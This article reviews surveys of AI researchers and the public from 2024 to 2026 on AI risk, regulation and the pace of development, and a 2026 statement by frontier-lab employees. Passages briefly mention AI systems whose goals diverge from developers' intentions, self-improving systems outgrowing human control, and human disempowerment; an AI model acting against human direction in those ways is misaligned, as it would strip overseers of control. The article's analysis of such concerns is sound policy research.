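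According to Scientific American, the headlines of January 2024 were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% is a median, so half of the respondents gave that figure or a higher one. The questions covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. AI Impacts concedes that it isn't clear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low.

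Sceptics could cite other answers from the same survey. 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. That question did not specify whose concerns it meant, so respondents could have been thinking of exaggerated public fears or of other researchers' arguments.

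Some critics tied the survey to regulation. AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to human survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher quoted by Scientific American, said that more and more people were reconsidering whether to let that movement "set the agenda" for AI companies and upcoming regulation. Her complaint is about the choice of topics and doesn't depend on how respondents answered. Neither her complaint nor the survey's extinction estimates show whether respondents supported regulation.

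Grace defends asking for such estimates by arguing that policy decisions are "big bets on guesses about the future". Forecasts can inform these decisions without settling them, since researchers who agree on the risk may disagree about whether a law would reduce it.

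## 2024 to 2026: researchers are asked about government action

None of ESPAI's published questions covered regulation, but three other teams asked researchers about government action between May and October 2024. Their results came out in 2025 and 2026, after companies had released much more capable models than the ones respondents knew when they answered.

### Too little regulation or too much

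*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a report by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, compares survey answers from 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 US adults. The public answered in mid-August 2024, and the experts between 14 August and 31 October. Pew drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, and kept only those who lived in the United States and confirmed that their work or research related to AI.

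The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research. Pew's list therefore included the kind of people Margaret Mitchell had criticised ESPAI for leaving out. This breadth also means a Pew "expert" could be a lawyer who has given a talk on AI but never trained a model.

The survey asked AI experts and the public whether they worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Both groups more often chose "not far enough", according to the report's chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain and colleagues, 2025). The unsure made up 21% of experts and 16% of the public. Among the public, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried that regulation would not go far enough.

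This question mixes what people want with what they expect. Two researchers could give opposite answers even if both want only one new law, which would require labels on AI-generated images. One expects Congress to pass nothing, so she worries about too little regulation. The other expects Congress to pass the labelling law and ten others, so he worries about too much. Expectations can also change quickly, and Pew finished both surveys before the presidential administration changed in January 2025.

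The question also covered AI as a whole, and many of these experts' concerns have little to do with frontier models. Seven in ten were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, about two-thirds about impersonation, and six in ten about misuse of data. One expert interviewed by Pew asked where the data from airport biometrics went. A strict privacy law might fully address that person's concern without placing any duty on a company that trains a frontier model.

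Only 15% of all the experts were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, while 47% were more excited than concerned. Most of the experts who feared lax regulation were therefore not pessimists about AI. Many people in the field evidently want firmer government action and also expect good things from the technology.

Pew's own summary went slightly further than its question supports. One heading reads, "Similar shares of the public and experts want more control and regulation of AI," but the percentages below it, 57% of experts and 55% of adults, are for wanting more control over how AI is used in their own lives, which companies could provide without regulation. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) later described Pew's result as a shared desire "for increased regulation". That is a natural inference, since people who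 worry about too little regulation usually want more, but Pew asked only about the worry and not about support for any particular rule.

Fifty-three percent of experts also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among the public, the figures were 62% and 59%. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, researchers also gave the US government and technology companies almost equal scores for trust.

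University experts were much more likely than company employees to distrust companies (60% to 39%), but the two groups held similar views of the government's ability. One expert at a nonprofit told Pew that regulation should be "limited" so that the country could compete, but in the same answer called the absence of guardrails "wild".

The expert figures are also less reliable than the public ones. Pew recruits its public panel by drawing home addresses at random and weights the answers, although Pew Research Center's *Methodology* puts the survey's cumulative response rate at only 3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or dropped out of it. Pew had no population benchmarks for AI experts, so it left their answers unweighted and describes them as representing only those who responded. The mix of respondents could matter a good deal, since 63% of the male experts but only 36%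 of the female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country.

### Now, later or never

In May 2024, a few months before Pew's fieldwork, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 US adults. They asked the researchers what governments should do about AI that might have subjective experience, defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, for example by seeing or feeling pain. A frontier model could be very dangerous without feeling anything, so the answers below are not about frontier risk in general.

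| Proposal, in paraphrase | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 68% agreed | 85% agreed |
| Developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience | 17% agreed, 59% disagreed | 41% agreed, 31% disagreed |
| Governments should regulate it now | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed | 66% agreed |
| Governments should ban it | 66% disagreed | 31% agreed, 41% disagreed |
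| Governments should never regulate it | 78% disagreed | 70% disagreed |

Each respondent saw seven of the fourteen statements, chosen at random, so about 290 researchers rated each statement. On immediate regulation, the difference between 41% and 40% is about three people.

The more interesting result comes from reading two rows together. If 78% of researchers reject "never" and only 41% accept "now", then at least 37% must reject "never" without accepting "now". (Different people rated the two statements, but random assignment makes the groups comparable.) More than a third of these researchers, in other words, wanted governments to keep the option of regulating without using it yet. A plain question about whether governments should regulate, like the one in the NLP metasurvey, forces such people to one side or the other. (The 41% who agreed in that survey match the 41% here only by coincidence.)

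By the same subtraction, at least 27% of researchers wanted developers to adopt safeguards now but did not agree that governments should regulate now. These researchers seem to prefer voluntary measures to binding ones, but Dreksler and colleagues point out that the statement on safeguards did not specify the risks or who might suffer from them. Some respondents may have agreed because they had fraud or faulty medical advice in mind, in which case their answers cannot be compared with those on government regulation.

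Timing probably explains much of the reluctance. The median researcher thought there was a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience already existed, and a 25% chance that they would exist by 2034. Regulating them in 2024 would have meant writing rules for something most respondents thought did not exist. A researcher could reject that as premature and still support immediate rules for existing frontier models, so neither the even split nor the 78% is evidence about researchers' views on regulating frontier AI.

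Researchers and the public also seem further apart here than in Pew's results. Support for immediate regulation of AI with subjective experience was 25 points higher among the public than among researchers, whereas both of Pew's groups leaned towards fearing too little regulation. Pew's experts included people from policy and ethics conferences, which may explain some of the contrast. The wording may also contribute, because agreeing to regulation now is a stronger commitment than choosing the larger of two worries.

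### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London (UCL), ran the largest of the three surveys. They collected the names of 165,226 authors from AI papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The archive is popular with company researchers, but the list also included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, was in English only, and offered no payment.

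The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the team kept the 4,260 who gave complete answers and had their consent recorded. That is 4.3% of those invited, close to the 4% that Katja Grace cited when she defended ESPAI's response rate of 15%. Her comparison somewhat favors ESPAI, because its 15% includes people who answered only some of the questions. If only people who finished are counted, the rates are about 5% for UCL and 14% for ESPAI. ESPAI's rate is still higher, perhaps because it paid respondents.

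Tech Brew (2025) reported that 40% of UCL's respondents were against developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour, whereas slightly more ESPAI respondents had preferred faster progress than slower progress. The wording can explain this apparent contradiction. "As quickly as possible" suggests dropping every precaution, which even a researcher who wants somewhat faster progress may well oppose. The 40% also didn't necessarily want a slowdown, since some could have been content with the current speed.

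A few of the survey's questions touched on regulation. Almost all respondents agreed that it was important for regulators to consider how AI affects different groups. But the question assumed that regulators would exist, and even a researcher who wants fewer rules could want the remaining ones enforced with attention to who is harmed. Another question was whether AI companies should be allowed to train their models on any publicly available text or images. This is close to a question about a specific rule, but the rule concerns copyright and would apply to a small image generator as much as to a frontier model.

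The team focused mostly on an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories and found no dominant worry. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Regulation was the main worry of 4.0%, but this category combines people who feared too little regulation, too much, or bad policy. One of them complained of "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions."

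Only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the "AI safety" focus on long-term, speculative risks, and argue that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology whose harms depend on how people use it. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a member of the team answered, "Our survey suggests not".

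The 3% doesn't support so broad an answer. Respondents could name only one worry, so the figure leaves out anyone who feared extinction a good deal but misinformation slightly more. The team separately counted another 4.0% who gave answers about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and stay under human direction. The result is also compatible with ESPAI's median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, because a researcher can accept that estimate and still worry most about something that is already happening.

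O'Donovan and colleagues argue that ESPAI's questions treated researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. They also note that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the series. The objection to probabilities is reasonable, because a median does not show how much respondents disagree. But an open question about a single worry also leaves out how seriously people take the dangers they rank second or third.

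Opponents of frontier regulation can cite the 3% figure and the finding that 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The UCL team instead concluded that policymakers and researchers should work on harms that already concern the public. When respondents picked from a list of possible harms, their top three matched the British public's: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

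O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey that asked 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to choose between two research goals. Of these, 77% gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. Most respondents chose the more cautious goal, but a company could adopt that goal without any law.

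### A majority for slowing or stopping

In the most recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to a news report of 7 November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Sandle presents this as a sign that unease about the pace of development has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

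If the sample is sound, that is a striking change from 2023, when about a third of ESPAI's respondents preferred slower progress. But part of the difference may come from the later survey's narrower subject. ESPAI covered AI progress in general, and a researcher could want to slow the largest models while hoping for faster work on medical imaging. If "slowing" and "stopping" were separate options in the later survey, supporters of a complete halt could also be a small minority within the majority.

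Like the ESPAI result, this one is about the pace of development and does not address how to slow it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

That paper, published in July, also proposes a survey that would be much more useful to legislators. Experts in the United States and China would say which risks they believe in and which methods of addressing each one are most promising. The paper predicts "many contradictory responses and no clear majority", but also that opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent. This is compatible with the result Sandle reports, because people can agree that development is too fast and disagree about how to slow it.

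### The employees who signed

In the same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. According to Fortune (2026), a central concern was the combination of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, and misalignment, in which a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended.

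The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The tools were meant to remove this difficulty, which was excluded by assumption in ESPAI's question about pace.

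The statement doesn't call for a particular law, licence, mandatory test or penalty, and it doesn't settle when anyone should use the tools or who would decide. The tools might one day help to enforce a treaty, but companies could also use them to keep a voluntary agreement. Comments from individual signatories show that people with different views could accept the wording. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like to see labs start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, even before the government becomes involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", which goes well beyond preparing an option.

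The statement has some advantages over a survey as evidence of opinion. Everyone who signed it endorsed the same sentence, and employees could sign even if they publish too little to appear on lists of conference authors. The signatories also include people whose work a pacing agreement would restrict, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement shows that senior leaders at several leading companies support preparing to slow down.

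The statement can't show how common support for its request is, because it lists only people who agree, while a survey also records disagreement. Its 1,171 signatures would be a majority of 2,000 eligible employees but less than 6% of 20,000, and not every signatory is a researcher. People who did not sign may never have seen the text, or may have worried about their employer's reaction. Many AI researchers reject the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and would have had little reason to sign. Employees could also have declined because they found the request too weak, if they wanted a licensing law at once, or too strong, if they wanted no government involvement.
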